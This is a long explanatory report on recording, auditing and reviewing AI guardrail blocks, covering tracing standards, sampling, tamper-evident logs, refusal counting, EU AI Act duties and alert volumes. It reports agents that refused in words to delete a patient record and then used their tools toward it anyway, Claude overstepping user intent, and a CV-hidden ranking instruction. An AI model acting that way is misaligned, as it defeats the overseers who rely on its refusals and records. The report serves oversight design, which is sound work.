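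Findings are separate from the decision because a single check can find several problems. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires a risk category and a severity for each finding. It also has optional fields for a score and the identifier, name and version of the policy that triggered the finding. In Microsoft's example, a guardrail records a hate speech finding with a score of 0.95 and high severity and then denies the request. These fields cover most of the table above, but a finding has no field for the threshold.

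The example code starts the span with the decision "allow" and changes it to "deny" once the check is complete. If the check crashed before that change, or a developer forgot to include it, the span could still record an approval. Starting with "unknown" would be safer.

The guardrail span proposal's place in the standard is unsettled. OpenTelemetry still labels the inference span as in development. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* redirects readers to a separate repository for all the generative AI conventions, which the project no longer maintains in the old one. Supporters of a guardrail span would presumably have to pursue it there. Meanwhile, Microsoft calls its event "microsoft.security.finding", a name that other companies' tools won't recognise unless somebody writes a translation.

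### What NeMo Guardrails and Traccia record

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's library for adding guardrails, which it calls rails, to AI applications. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* describes a trace with one span for the whole request, a span beneath it for each rail that ran, and spans below those for each action the rail took and each model it called. The default engine records each rail's type and name, its decisions, and whether it stopped the request. An investigator can therefore see that an output rail acted, and often see details of the preceding model call, but the listed fields don't include the rule's version or a score.

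NVIDIA's newer engine, IORails, has a field for the human-readable reason for a block, but fills it in only when a developer switches on content capture. NVIDIA's *Tracing Guardrails* explains that content capture is off by default because prompts and answers can include sensitive information. So a default IORails trace shows which rail blocked a request but not why. The privacy concern is reasonable, but it's a shame that the same switch controls both prompts and reasons, because a short category such as "violence" would reveal far less than a prompt.

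Tracing can also be switched on without recording anything. IORails passes its spans to a component that the application has to configure separately, and if nobody has done so, it silently discards every span. The test from the previous section, sending a prompt that should trigger a block, would catch this as long as someone also looks for the trace.

Traccia, a commercial platform built on OpenTelemetry, tries to find guardrail activity in traces from many different products. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, describe their company's system, which sorts the evidence that a guardrail acted into three tiers:

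- Tier A: the developer has explicitly labelled a step as a guardrail.
- Tier B: the model provider has sent a signal, such as a content filter finish reason or a safety rating.
- Tier C: keywords in a tool's error message suggest that a guardrail acted.

This ranking is sensible, and it's useful to record the tier instead of merging all blocks into one count. Tier A covers only the steps that developers remembered to label. Tier B evidence disappears if a gateway drops the finish reason, as Bifrost did. Tier C is a guess, since an error message containing "blocked" could come from a firewall. If a company's tier C count doubles, it should probably read some of the messages before concluding anything about misuse.

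After each trace ends, Traccia also infers what the agent can do, such as call a model or use tools, and lists any expected guardrails missing from the trace, which can reveal gaps in scanning. Because the check relies on the trace, a guardrail that ran without leaving a span would also appear to be missing.

### How sampling loses blocks

Traces of AI systems can be large, so companies often keep only a random sample. This works well for ordinary engineering. If an application handles a million requests a day, a 5% sample contains 50,000 traces, which is plenty to estimate a typical response time.

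Random sampling works badly for rare events that matter individually. If a company keeps 5% of traces at random, each block has a 95% chance of being discarded. If one account triggers three blocks, the chance that none is kept is about 86% (0.95³), and the chance that all three are kept is one in 8,000 (0.05³). The account would need to trigger 14 blocks before the company was more likely than not to keep at least one.

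The simplest form of sampling decides whether to keep a request's trace when the request starts. It can't favour traces with blocks because nobody knows yet whether a guardrail will act. Tail sampling holds the spans until the request finishes and then decides. A company can set it to keep, for example, every trace in which a guardrail stopped something, plus 5% of the rest.

This needn't require much more storage. If 1% of the million requests end in a block, the company keeps 10,000 blocked traces and 49,500 others, which is 19% more than before. Blocks now make up about 17% of the stored traces instead of 1%, so the analysts have to correct for the rule by counting each stored unblocked trace as 20 requests.

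Tail sampling misses a verdict that arrives after the sampler has kept or discarded the trace, which could happen when a filter runs late or a human takes an hour to review an action. It also can't detect a block that an earlier layer turned into an apparent success, or a model's refusal written in ordinary prose.

The rule also discards most of the requests around a block. A user might send nine harmless-looking requests before the tenth triggers a filter, and a reviewer would want to see all ten. If the software samples by account instead of by request, it stores the full history of each sampled account but nothing from the other 95%.

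The company would do better to keep a short record of every decision, full traces for blocks, and a small sample of everything else. If a record with the fields listed above takes 500 bytes, a million records a day take up about half a gigabyte, which is cheap to store.

### What an auditor would need

Even a complete set of records may not let an outsider judge what happened. The five auditing conditions mentioned earlier, from Nian and colleagues, each make a specific demand on the record:

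- Action recoverability means that the record contains enough detail to reconstruct each relevant action. A log may note that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the results, so the auditor knows about the action without being able to reconstruct it.
- Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes retries, approvals, fallbacks and handovers between agents.
- Policy checkability means that an auditor can mechanically determine whether the agent followed a given rule.
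- Responsibility attribution means that the auditor can follow the chain from an action back to whoever or whatever started it. If agent A gives a task to agent B, which calls an outside service, a record of B's call alone is not enough.
- Evidence integrity means that the record is protected against undetected changes.

The third condition matters when, for example, a company requires an agent to get approval before using a certain tool. If the record has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied, no matter how many events the company has logged. Nian and colleagues prove this as a proposition and describe it as "not a deep result", but it means that companies should write their rules before they design their logs.

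Nian and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with the second condition. When a step is missing from a record, an auditor often can't tell whether it never happened or nobody recorded it. Explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might help, but the researchers leave the question open.

Their evidence comes from three separate studies. In the first, a scanning tool found 617 security problems in six prominent open-source agent projects. It rated 269 of them (44%) as critical, and 64% of the total involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings are only indirect evidence about auditing, because a project with a dangerous tool can still have excellent logs.

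The runtime test of Aegis, the filter on agents' actions described earlier, is more directly relevant. Aegis checked 1,000 tool calls in a row and produced signed records of its decisions. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is negligible. This is good evidence that companies can keep strong records without slowing their agents much, although it doesn't cover the cost of storing the records or paying someone to read them.

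The last study examined what an auditor can recover when the logs are missing. Its method hides a statistical pattern in the words each agent generates, so someone with the right key can tell which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. The tests had four to six agents, so random guessing might be right 17% to 25% of the time, depending on how strictly the researchers scored it. A more basic limit for guardrails is that the method only works on surviving text, and a blocked answer usually leaves none.

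### Tamper evidence and the problem of completeness

A record is weak evidence if the company under investigation could have edited it. Bengio and colleagues include tamper-evident action logs among their example practices for making agents auditable. These logs make changes detectable but don't prevent them.

The usual method relies on hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from some data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different hash. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

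hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, and hᵢ is the resulting hash. If someone later changes the second entry, its hash no longer matches the stored one, and neither does any later hash, because each depends on the one before it.

Someone who controls the entire log could change an entry without detection by recomputing all the later hashes. Keeping a copy of a hash where they can't alter it makes such changes detectable. For example, if an auditor receives the final hash every evening, anyone who rewrites Monday's entries on Tuesday will produce a hash that doesn't match the auditor's copy.

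Nian and colleagues rank this protection on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries undetected. Level 1 is an append-only log, whose entries nobody can delete or reorder. Level 2 adds the hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which let a third party check the record without trusting the original system. Aegis reaches level 3. Very few of the other approaches Nian and colleagues survey protect their records at all.

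Traccia attaches a hash to each package of evidence when a company exports it. If someone keeps the hash separately, it can reveal changes made after the export, but not changes made before it.

An auditor wants to know whether a log is complete as well as whether its entries have been altered, and completeness is harder to check. A hash chain helps much less with completeness, because the chain is still valid if a guardrail's decision never reached the log. Signatures don't reveal the omission either, because they cover only records that were made.

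To detect missing log entries, an auditor needs an independent count of requests. A provider's bill could supply one. If the bill lists 10,000 requests and the company's log contains 9,940, 60 are missing, though the auditor can't tell whether any of them were blocks. The two counts must come from separate systems, or one fault could remove the same requests from both.

### Counting refusals separately from errors

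*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a way to do part of this accounting routinely. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Kamimura was responding to a January 2026 incident involving Grok, xAI's AI model. By Kamimura's account, Grok generated millions of harmful images while xAI claimed that its moderation was working, and outsiders had no way to check.

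Under the proposal, an AI system records an ATTEMPT as soon as a request arrives, before any safety check. It later records exactly one outcome for that attempt: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced content, or ERROR if something broke. The totals must then satisfy:

ATTEMPT = DENY + GENERATE + ERROR

Recording each attempt before its outcome makes selective logging detectable. If a company logged only its successful refusals, an auditor could spot the attempts with no recorded outcome. Keeping DENY separate from ERROR also addresses the flattening described in the previous section, at least on paper, because safety blocks and server faults are labelled differently from the start.

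The system signs each record and sends it to a transparency service, an append-only log that another organisation can run. The service returns a receipt proving that it holds the record. Kamimura leaves it to auditors, not the service, to check the totals.

Suppose a service registers 1,000 attempts, 30 denials, 960 generations and 10 errors. The totals balance, but that rules out fewer problems than it might seem:

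| What goes wrong | Do the totals still balance? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt has no outcome | No | The totals themselves |
| One attempt has two outcomes and another has none | Yes | Matching each outcome to its attempt |
| The software records a block as an error | Yes | A test prompt that should cause a denial |
| Someone removes an attempt and its outcome | Yes | The transparency service's own log |
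| The system never records an attempt | Yes | An independent count of requests |
| The system records a denial but answers anyway | Yes | The answer, if someone has a copy |

Kamimura acknowledges most of these limits, including that a system that bypasses logging will escape detection. The draft requires auditors to match individual outcomes as well as totals. A receipt proves that the system recorded a refusal at a certain time, but not that the refusal was correct or that the user didn't get the requested content.

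Recording a block as an error is perhaps the most likely failure in practice, because it can happen without bad intent. If a gateway has already turned the block into a fault, an application that accurately logs what it received will record an ERROR. Kamimura suggests that many errors could be a sign of hostile requests, so a rise in the error count is worth investigating.

If one model refuses a request and automatic fallback sends it to another model that answers, the system should record two attempts, because each attempt can have only one outcome. Otherwise the record will probably show a single GENERATE and look complete, even though it omits the refusal.

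The October 2026 version of this proposal is an individual draft without the IETF's endorsement, and Kamimura knows of no outside organisation that has implemented it. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records as evidence. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a different IETF draft, covers signed records of whole agent conversations, including messages and tool calls. Those records would give an investigator much more context, but the company would hold much more sensitive material.

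### Block rates, errors and misleading refusals

A complete and tamper-evident log can still mislead people who count the wrong thing. The block rate, for example, mixes the guardrail's mistakes with what users happen to ask for:

block rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

p is the share of requests that the guardrail should block, a is the share of those requests that it wrongly approves, and b is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks.

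A guardrail's block rate does not show how many messages it wrongly approved or wrongly blocked. In the tests in *Persona Guardrail*, a general-purpose AI judge approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. With a refined list of what the agent was supposed to do, the judge approved only 4.7% of them, and the share of legitimate messages it wrongly blocked stayed at about 3.7%.

If 1% of real requests deserved a block, the block rate with those error rates would rise only from 4.4% to 4.6%, so a dashboard of blocks would barely change. Yet the improved guardrail would miss less than a fifth as many bad requests as before. About 79% of its blocks would be mistakes. If 10% of requests deserved a block, the same guardrail would block 12.9% of all requests, and only about 26% of those blocks would be mistakes. The researchers generated most of their test messages artificially, so the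 rates in real use may be different, but the arithmetic holds for any guardrail. To learn the error rates, a company needs people to judge a sample of the guardrail's decisions, including approvals.

A refusal in a model's own words can also mislead because an agent may refuse and then act anyway. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven models access to files and a tool for running code, then asked each one to delete a patient's record "just for fun".

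Six of the seven models refused in words, but four of them (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) then used their tools anyway. In one recorded run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times, and then tried to run code that would remove the record. The seventh model, Mistral-7B, didn't refuse but took no unsafe action.

This was a small pilot on models that are now old, with one run per model on this task. The scoring was also strict, since any tool use counted as a failure, even just reading the file. The result therefore doesn't establish that most current agents behave like this. But it does show that a log of refusals is poor evidence of what an agent did. Counting refusals would have given six successes, but only two of those six models had refused and left the files alone.

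Yu and colleagues worry that companies could cite such refusals as proof of diligence. They propose a check that compares each tool call with what the agent has already declared. When they replayed their recorded failures, the check flagged every one before the agent changed anything. This result is encouraging but expected, because they adapted the check from the program that had scored the same experiment. Even without this check, a company that records refusals and tool calls in one trace can search for traces in which an action follows a refusal.

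### The privacy objection to storing prompts

Reviewers usually need to read the prompt to judge whether a block was right. But people tell AI systems about their health, their relationships and their employers' secrets, and a store of blocked prompts would be especially sensitive. A false alarm could expose an innocent person's embarrassing question to a stranger. The store would also attract thieves and could accumulate the material the guardrails are meant to stop.

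One response, proposed by Kamimura, is to store a hash of the prompt instead of its text. If a user or the company later produces the text, an auditor can hash it and confirm that it matches the record. This helps settle disputes about a known prompt, but it's nearly useless to a safety team looking for danger, because nobody can read a hash or search it for similar requests. Hashing also doesn't fully protect privacy, since someone with a list of likely prompts can hash each one and look for a match.

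Redaction keeps more of the meaning. Traccia can replace personal details such as e-mail addresses with labels before any record leaves the application. It finds them by matching patterns, which should work well for e-mail addresses but badly for a description like "my neighbour with the red car". Redaction can also remove too much, such as the name of a person the user plans to hurt, which may be the most important word in the record.

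Companies can partly address this by limiting who can see which records. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions include an optional event that can record prompts and answers separately from the main trace. Engineers could then use the traces every day without access to the text, while a few reviewers could open it for a specific case. Kamimura similarly recommends that companies record pseudonyms and keep the list linking them to real identities separately, under tighter control.

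Short retention limits the damage from a leak but makes old events harder to investigate. Kamimura suggests keeping refusal records for at least six months in a basic system and for five years or more where the stakes are highest, and the law sets minimum periods for some systems. Those periods are reasonable for a verdict and a rule number but hard to justify for the full text of millions of conversations.

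A company could keep the text for 30 days and the decision record for several years, with only a hash of the text in the record. Deleting the text then doesn't break the hash chain, as it would if the text itself were in the chain. Traccia similarly stores human reviews and incident reports apart from the raw traces, so routine deletion of the traces doesn't remove them.

But a reviewer who opens a case on day 31 would find the verdict and score without the prompt. The deletion date should therefore depend on whether anyone has dealt with the flag. A company could delete the text of unflagged conversations on schedule and keep flagged text until a reviewer closes the case.

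## What the law requires to be logged

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These rules don't mention guardrails and won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. At the end of 2026, a company that deletes every record of a block within a day is not breaking the Act's logging rules, unless a regulator has ordered it to keep the records.

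### Which systems are high-risk

Whether a system is "high-risk" depends on what it is for, not on how powerful its underlying model is. A simple program that sorts job applications can be high-risk even if a frontier chatbot is not.

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if its use is listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples, and calls these systems "stand-alone". A system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a medical device that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an independent assessment before sale.

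A system with an Annex III use can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. The provider makes that judgement and must document it before selling the system.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Among other changes, it clarified that a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Features that only add convenience or improve performance don't have a safety function.

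A guardrail could fit this definition, for example a filter that stops a medical device's software from recommending a dangerous dose. The same filter on a general chatbot would not make the chatbot high-risk, because the chatbot isn't a product covered by the Annex I laws.

### Article 12: the ability to record events

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The system must be able to record events that are relevant to three purposes:

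- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or which may amount to a substantial modification of it
- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use

Whether a block is a relevant event depends mostly on the Act's technical meaning of "risk". A system presents a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable in normal or foreseeable use. If a guardrail blocks the same dangerous recommendation 40 times in a week, the blocks seem clearly relevant because the system keeps producing that recommendation. A single block of a user's request for help with an attack is less clearly relevant, because it is evidence about the user and may reveal no fault in the system. The Act's high-risk rules are largely product safety law, and their logs are meant for finding faulty products,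 while a safety team or the police would often be more interested in the user.

The words "substantial modification" may extend the logging requirement to a different kind of event. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that the term means a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If a deployer switched off a guardrail, there would be a good case for logging that change, whether or not individual blocks must be logged.

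The Act does not specify which data to record, as aai-institute notes in its guide to record-keeping. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out wanted people on camera footage. Logs of these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act does not require other types of system to record who checked their output. For a hiring tool, a log that describes a safety block as "request failed" might satisfy a lenient reading of Article 12, even though it would not help anyone find a risk.

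Article 12 governs how a system is designed, so a system can comply even if nobody reads its log.

### Articles 19 and 26: keeping the log and monitoring the system

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

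Neither article adds to what the system has to record. If a block never reached the log, there is nothing to keep.

Both duties also cover only logs under the company's control, which could be a serious limit when several companies supply parts of a system. Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool built on a third company's AI model. The model company's classifier blocks a request and returns only a finish reason. The toolmaker can log that, but the category and score may exist only on the model company's servers. The employer and the toolmaker don't control that record, and the model company may not count as the provider of the high-risk system. The six-month rule therefore might not cover the most informative record of the block.

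Contracts can partly fix this, for example by giving the employer a right to export the records. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns that a system often outlasts the contract with the company that hosts it, so an employer that relies on that company's logs may lose access to them when the contract ends.

Article 26(5) comes closest to requiring someone to read the log. According to the European Commission, deployers must monitor a high-risk system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. An employer must therefore review blocked requests every week if the instructions require it, but could plausibly monitor only the system's accuracy and uptime if they don't mention blocks.

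Article 72 also requires providers to monitor their systems under a written plan. The July 2026 amendment gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a template. But the amendment removed the Commission's power to make a template binding, so providers will be largely free to decide whether their plans involve anyone reading about blocks.

A deployer who has reason to think that a system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. That duty starts only once somebody has noticed a problem, which gives deployers an incentive not to open the log. A deployer who never opens it may well be breaching the duty to monitor, but a regulator would struggle to find out.

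IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question, or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. As evidence of human oversight, IAPP looks for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the event that triggers a review, and the route for escalating a case, rather than an organisational chart. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to appoint competent people with authority, but it doesn't specify what should trigger a review or how a case should be escalated.

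### A hiring tool, a chatbot and a coding agent

A hiring tool that ranks applicants is high-risk under the Act because Annex III lists employment. It could not easily use the exemption for harmless systems, since that exemption doesn't cover any system that profiles people.

An applicant might hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to rank it first. If a guardrail catches this, the event is relevant to risk because a successful attack would make the ranking unfair to the other applicants. The tool should be able to log the attempt, and the companies that control the log should keep it for six months.

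If a recruiter asks the tool to reject all applicants over 50 and the model refuses, the refusal is also arguably relevant, since discrimination is a foreseeable misuse of a hiring tool. If the software recognises and logs the refusal, the employer, as the deployer, holds the evidence about its own recruiter. Whether anyone in the company looks at it depends on the instructions for use and the employer's diligence.

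A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people can ask it dangerous questions. The law firm CMS places chatbots in the "limited risk" category, where the main duty is to tell users they are dealing with an AI system. If a user asks for help planning a shooting and the chatbot refuses, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not require a record of the exchange. However, a company that adapts the chatbot to screen job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the logging duties.

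The Act also affects chatbots' records indirectly. The July 2026 amendment put the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, in charge of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT and Claude's own apps fit that description. The AI Office can order their makers to retain any data it considers necessary for checking compliance, and can fine them if they don't. Such an order can stop a scheduled deletion, but it doesn't help if the company has already deleted the log or never made one.

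The amendment also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers general-purpose systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The Official Journal of the European Union lists prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards, and calls for providers to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. The ban doesn't require logging, but the safeguards must "demonstrably" prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, and a provider would find that hard to demonstrate without a record of what its filters stopped.

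A coding agent is also normally outside the high-risk category, because writing software is not an Annex III use. If such an agent were blocked from deleting a production database or sending a customer's data to an unknown server, the Act would not require a log of the block. The agent might fall under the employment heading if an employer used its records to evaluate programmers, and it could also qualify as high-risk if it served as a safety component in running a water supply. In those cases the duty to log would follow from the agent's role, regardless of how dangerous the blocked action was.

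### When the duties apply

The logging duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because the technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. It published the amending regulation on 24 July 2026, and the regulation entered into force three days later.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 12, 19 and 26 start to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems |
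| 2 August 2028 | The same articles start to apply to high-risk systems built into products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies without adding logging. Many AI products change every few months, so some exemptions may not last long. That depends largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying model or a replaced guardrail as a significant change.

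The amendment took AI in machines, such as industrial robots, out of most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect Articles 12 and 19, among others. Article 26 isn't on the list, so a factory that uses such a robot may have no equivalent duty to keep its logs.

### What the technical standards add

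The Act leaves the details of logging to voluntary technical standards. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Most companies will probably follow the standards, so the standards could determine in practice whether blocks are logged.

The two relevant standards are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that refers to it and connects it to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached the final draft stage and the European text had gone out to national standards bodies for comment. The European standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply, so another delay would leave companies with very little time.

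CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the 2025 draft of the international standard, groups the triggers for logging into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The named triggers include software errors, potential attacks, users' requests and the outcomes of those requests. A guardrail's block is not among them, but it could count as the outcome of a request or, in some cases, as a potential attack. The draft also gives events "triggered by threshold violations or policy rules" as an example of what a system might log, and this description fits most guardrails.

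VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the information that the draft requires in a log, including error codes, severity, retries, fallback mechanisms, notices to the user and escalation. These records would preserve much of what is lost when a second model answers a request that the first one refused. But the list is organised around errors. Azure returns a success code when it blocks an answer, so an application that relies on that code would have no error to log.

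The draft's most useful requirement may be that companies, which choose what events to log according to risk, must explain and justify their criteria in their technical documentation. The documentation must also recommend how often to monitor relevant events. A provider would therefore have to defend to an auditor any decision to leave blocks out of the log, and if it did log them, recommend how often someone should check them. If that recommendation also appeared in the instructions for use, Article 26(5) would require the deployer to follow it.

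The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur. A blocked tool call fits this definition quite well, for example when an agent is stopped from sending an e-mail. But the draft defines the goal of traceability as being able to verify that the system operated as sold and within its intended purpose. This is the product safety view again, and it gives a company little reason to record what a block revealed about a user.

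The same draft could extend retention well beyond six months. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the company would have to keep its logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. For example, a patient might learn two years later that a faulty AI diagnosis delayed their treatment, and logs kept for only six months would be gone. Both drafts can still change before publication.

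### How retention fits with data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by contrast limits logging. Companies may hold only the personal data they need, and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as they need it. A hiring tool's log contains a lot of personal data, and a blocked request may reveal an applicant's illness or pregnancy.

The AI Act doesn't override the GDPR. Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep logs for at least six months unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. This seems to let a company cite the GDPR and delete its logs after a week.

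The GDPR's general principle of short retention probably doesn't override the six-month minimum for keeping logs. The GDPR sets no general number of days and instead requires that keeping the data be necessary. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation is a ground for processing personal data, and people's right to have data erased is limited when a company needs the data to meet such an obligation. A legal duty to keep a log for six months is therefore a good reason to keep it that long. If the general principle were enough to defeat the minimum, the minimum would hardly ever apply. The exception to the minimum makes more sense for specific rules, such as a national law that orders the deletion of a certain type of record after 30 days. Courts haven't been able to test this because the duties don't apply yet.

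The conflict also shrinks if a company keeps its decision records for longer than the text of prompts. Article 12 allows this because it doesn't require logging the input itself, except for biometric identification. Someone investigating whether the tool treated older applicants unfairly may still need to see what the recruiter typed, but a stronger need for the text also makes it easier to justify keeping it under the GDPR.

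After six months, the company has to justify further storage by the system's purpose. If applicants have a year to bring a discrimination claim, for instance, it seems reasonable to keep the relevant records for that year, but not to keep every prompt indefinitely in case it proves useful.

The AI Act sets no minimum period for keeping logs of the general chatbot or the coding agent that could be weighed against the GDPR. A company can still keep records of blocks, typically by relying on its legitimate interest in preventing misuse, but it has to justify this itself and choose a retention period it can defend. EU law therefore supports keeping logs most firmly for systems like hiring tools, where a block is most likely to reveal a fault or an unfair decision. Its support is weaker for general chatbots, although their users are more likely to reveal a plan to hurt someone.

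### A broader duty in China

China's rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023, come closer to requiring a record of the block itself. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video, including chatbots, whether or not the service is labelled high-risk. Article 10 requires providers to check what users enter and what the system produces. Providers that find illegal or harmful content must act on it, keep records and report to the authorities.

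The Chinese rules also show the danger of a broad logging duty. Illegal content in China includes political speech the government forbids, so records that might warn of an attack could also identify dissidents.

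## From a stored record to an alert that a person reads

However complete a log is, nobody learns of a problem from it until they open it. To respond faster, a company needs software that picks out the few records worth interrupting someone for, and people with enough time to read the alerts. Both are difficult, largely because dangerous events are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

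### The steps from a flag to a human decision

An alert is a signal sent to a named person or team, for example by text message. A threshold is the score or number of events at which software raises a flag or sends an alert. Alerts that need judgement usually go into a review queue, a list of cases waiting for a reviewer. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise, such as a manager who can approve a call to the police.

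A typical case starts when a classifier scores a message above the threshold. Software groups the flag with any related ones and puts the case in the queue, ideally with the most urgent first. A reviewer reads enough of the surrounding conversation to judge the message, then dismisses the case, acts on it or escalates it.

ai-tool-guard's *Complete Audit Trail* includes example code that shows how much depends on the threshold. The code logs every decision about an agent's tool calls, but raises an alert only when one session has three denials within 60 seconds. This would catch an agent that keeps trying the same forbidden action. It would miss an agent that hits a denial every 31 seconds, which adds up to more than 100 an hour, and a new session starts the count again from zero.

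The rule also doesn't depend on how serious a denial is. The only denial in the page's sample log is of an attempt to use "purgeAll", a tool that deletes data in bulk and has a risk level of "critical". One denial is below the threshold, so the attempt would not trigger an alert.

Even when the alert fires, the code only prints a line to the application's error output and adds a span to the trace. Both are still records, and a developer would have to connect them to a pager or a queue before anyone got a warning. The alert also fires on the third denial and on every further denial within the minute until someone clears the count, so ten denials in a minute would produce eight alerts about one incident. Although this is only example code, developers do copy examples.

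Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also counts denials before it involves a person. In its "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a denial goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. If Claude Code has no user interface, there is nobody to ask, so the system ends the process.

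A session could include 19 scattered denials without reaching the limit. That's reasonable if most denials are mistakes or minor overreach, but it would be a poor rule for a security team that wants to hear about the first attempt to send data outside the company.

### Why most alerts are false

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

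| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 |
| Missed or correctly ignored | 10 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,910 |

The reviewers get about 10,090 alerts, of which 90 (0.9%) are real. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 840 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 105 people. The detector still classifies 99.9% of all conversations correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would be correct 99.999% of the time, so accuracy is nearly useless for judging detectors of rare dangers.

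The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is:

share real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of conversations that are dangerous, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. Because p is so small, catching more of the dangerous conversations barely raises the share of alerts that are real. Even if the detector caught all 100, that share would rise only to 1%. For half the alerts to be real, f would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 111,000.

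An f of 0.1% is already optimistic. *Persona Guardrail* reports that Uber's guardrail wrongly blocked 3.7% of legitimate requests. At that rate, the chatbot would produce 370,000 alerts a day, and the company would need about 3,855 reviewers. On samples that represented one agent's production traffic, the guardrail wrongly blocked no more than 1% of legitimate requests, but even 1% would mean 100,000 false alarms a day. Uber's guardrail has a different job, which is to keep an agent to its intended tasks. A wrong block there causes a user some annoyance but needs no reviewer, so Uber can tolerate far more of them.

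A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold or adding a second check, but it will then usually miss more real cases. Anthropic measured this trade-off for auto mode, which has a quick filter followed by a slower classifier that reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the classifier cut this to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, adding the classifier raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

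If those rates applied to the chatbot, the quick filter alone would find 93 of the 100 dangerous conversations and raise 850,000 false alarms. Adding the second check would reduce those numbers to 83 and 40,000. The system would miss ten more real cases, but no company could read 850,000 alerts a day, so most of those ten would probably go unread without the second check. The comparison is rough because the classifiers judge coding actions, and the 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases.

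A company that wants someone to read every alert within an hour needs more reviewers than the average volume requires, or a good way to put urgent cases first. The 105 reviewers in the illustration would work in three shifts of 35, which is just enough to handle the average of 420 alerts an hour. If twice as many arrived in one evening hour, the team would end it with 420 unread alerts and no spare time to catch up.

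### Scoring an account's history

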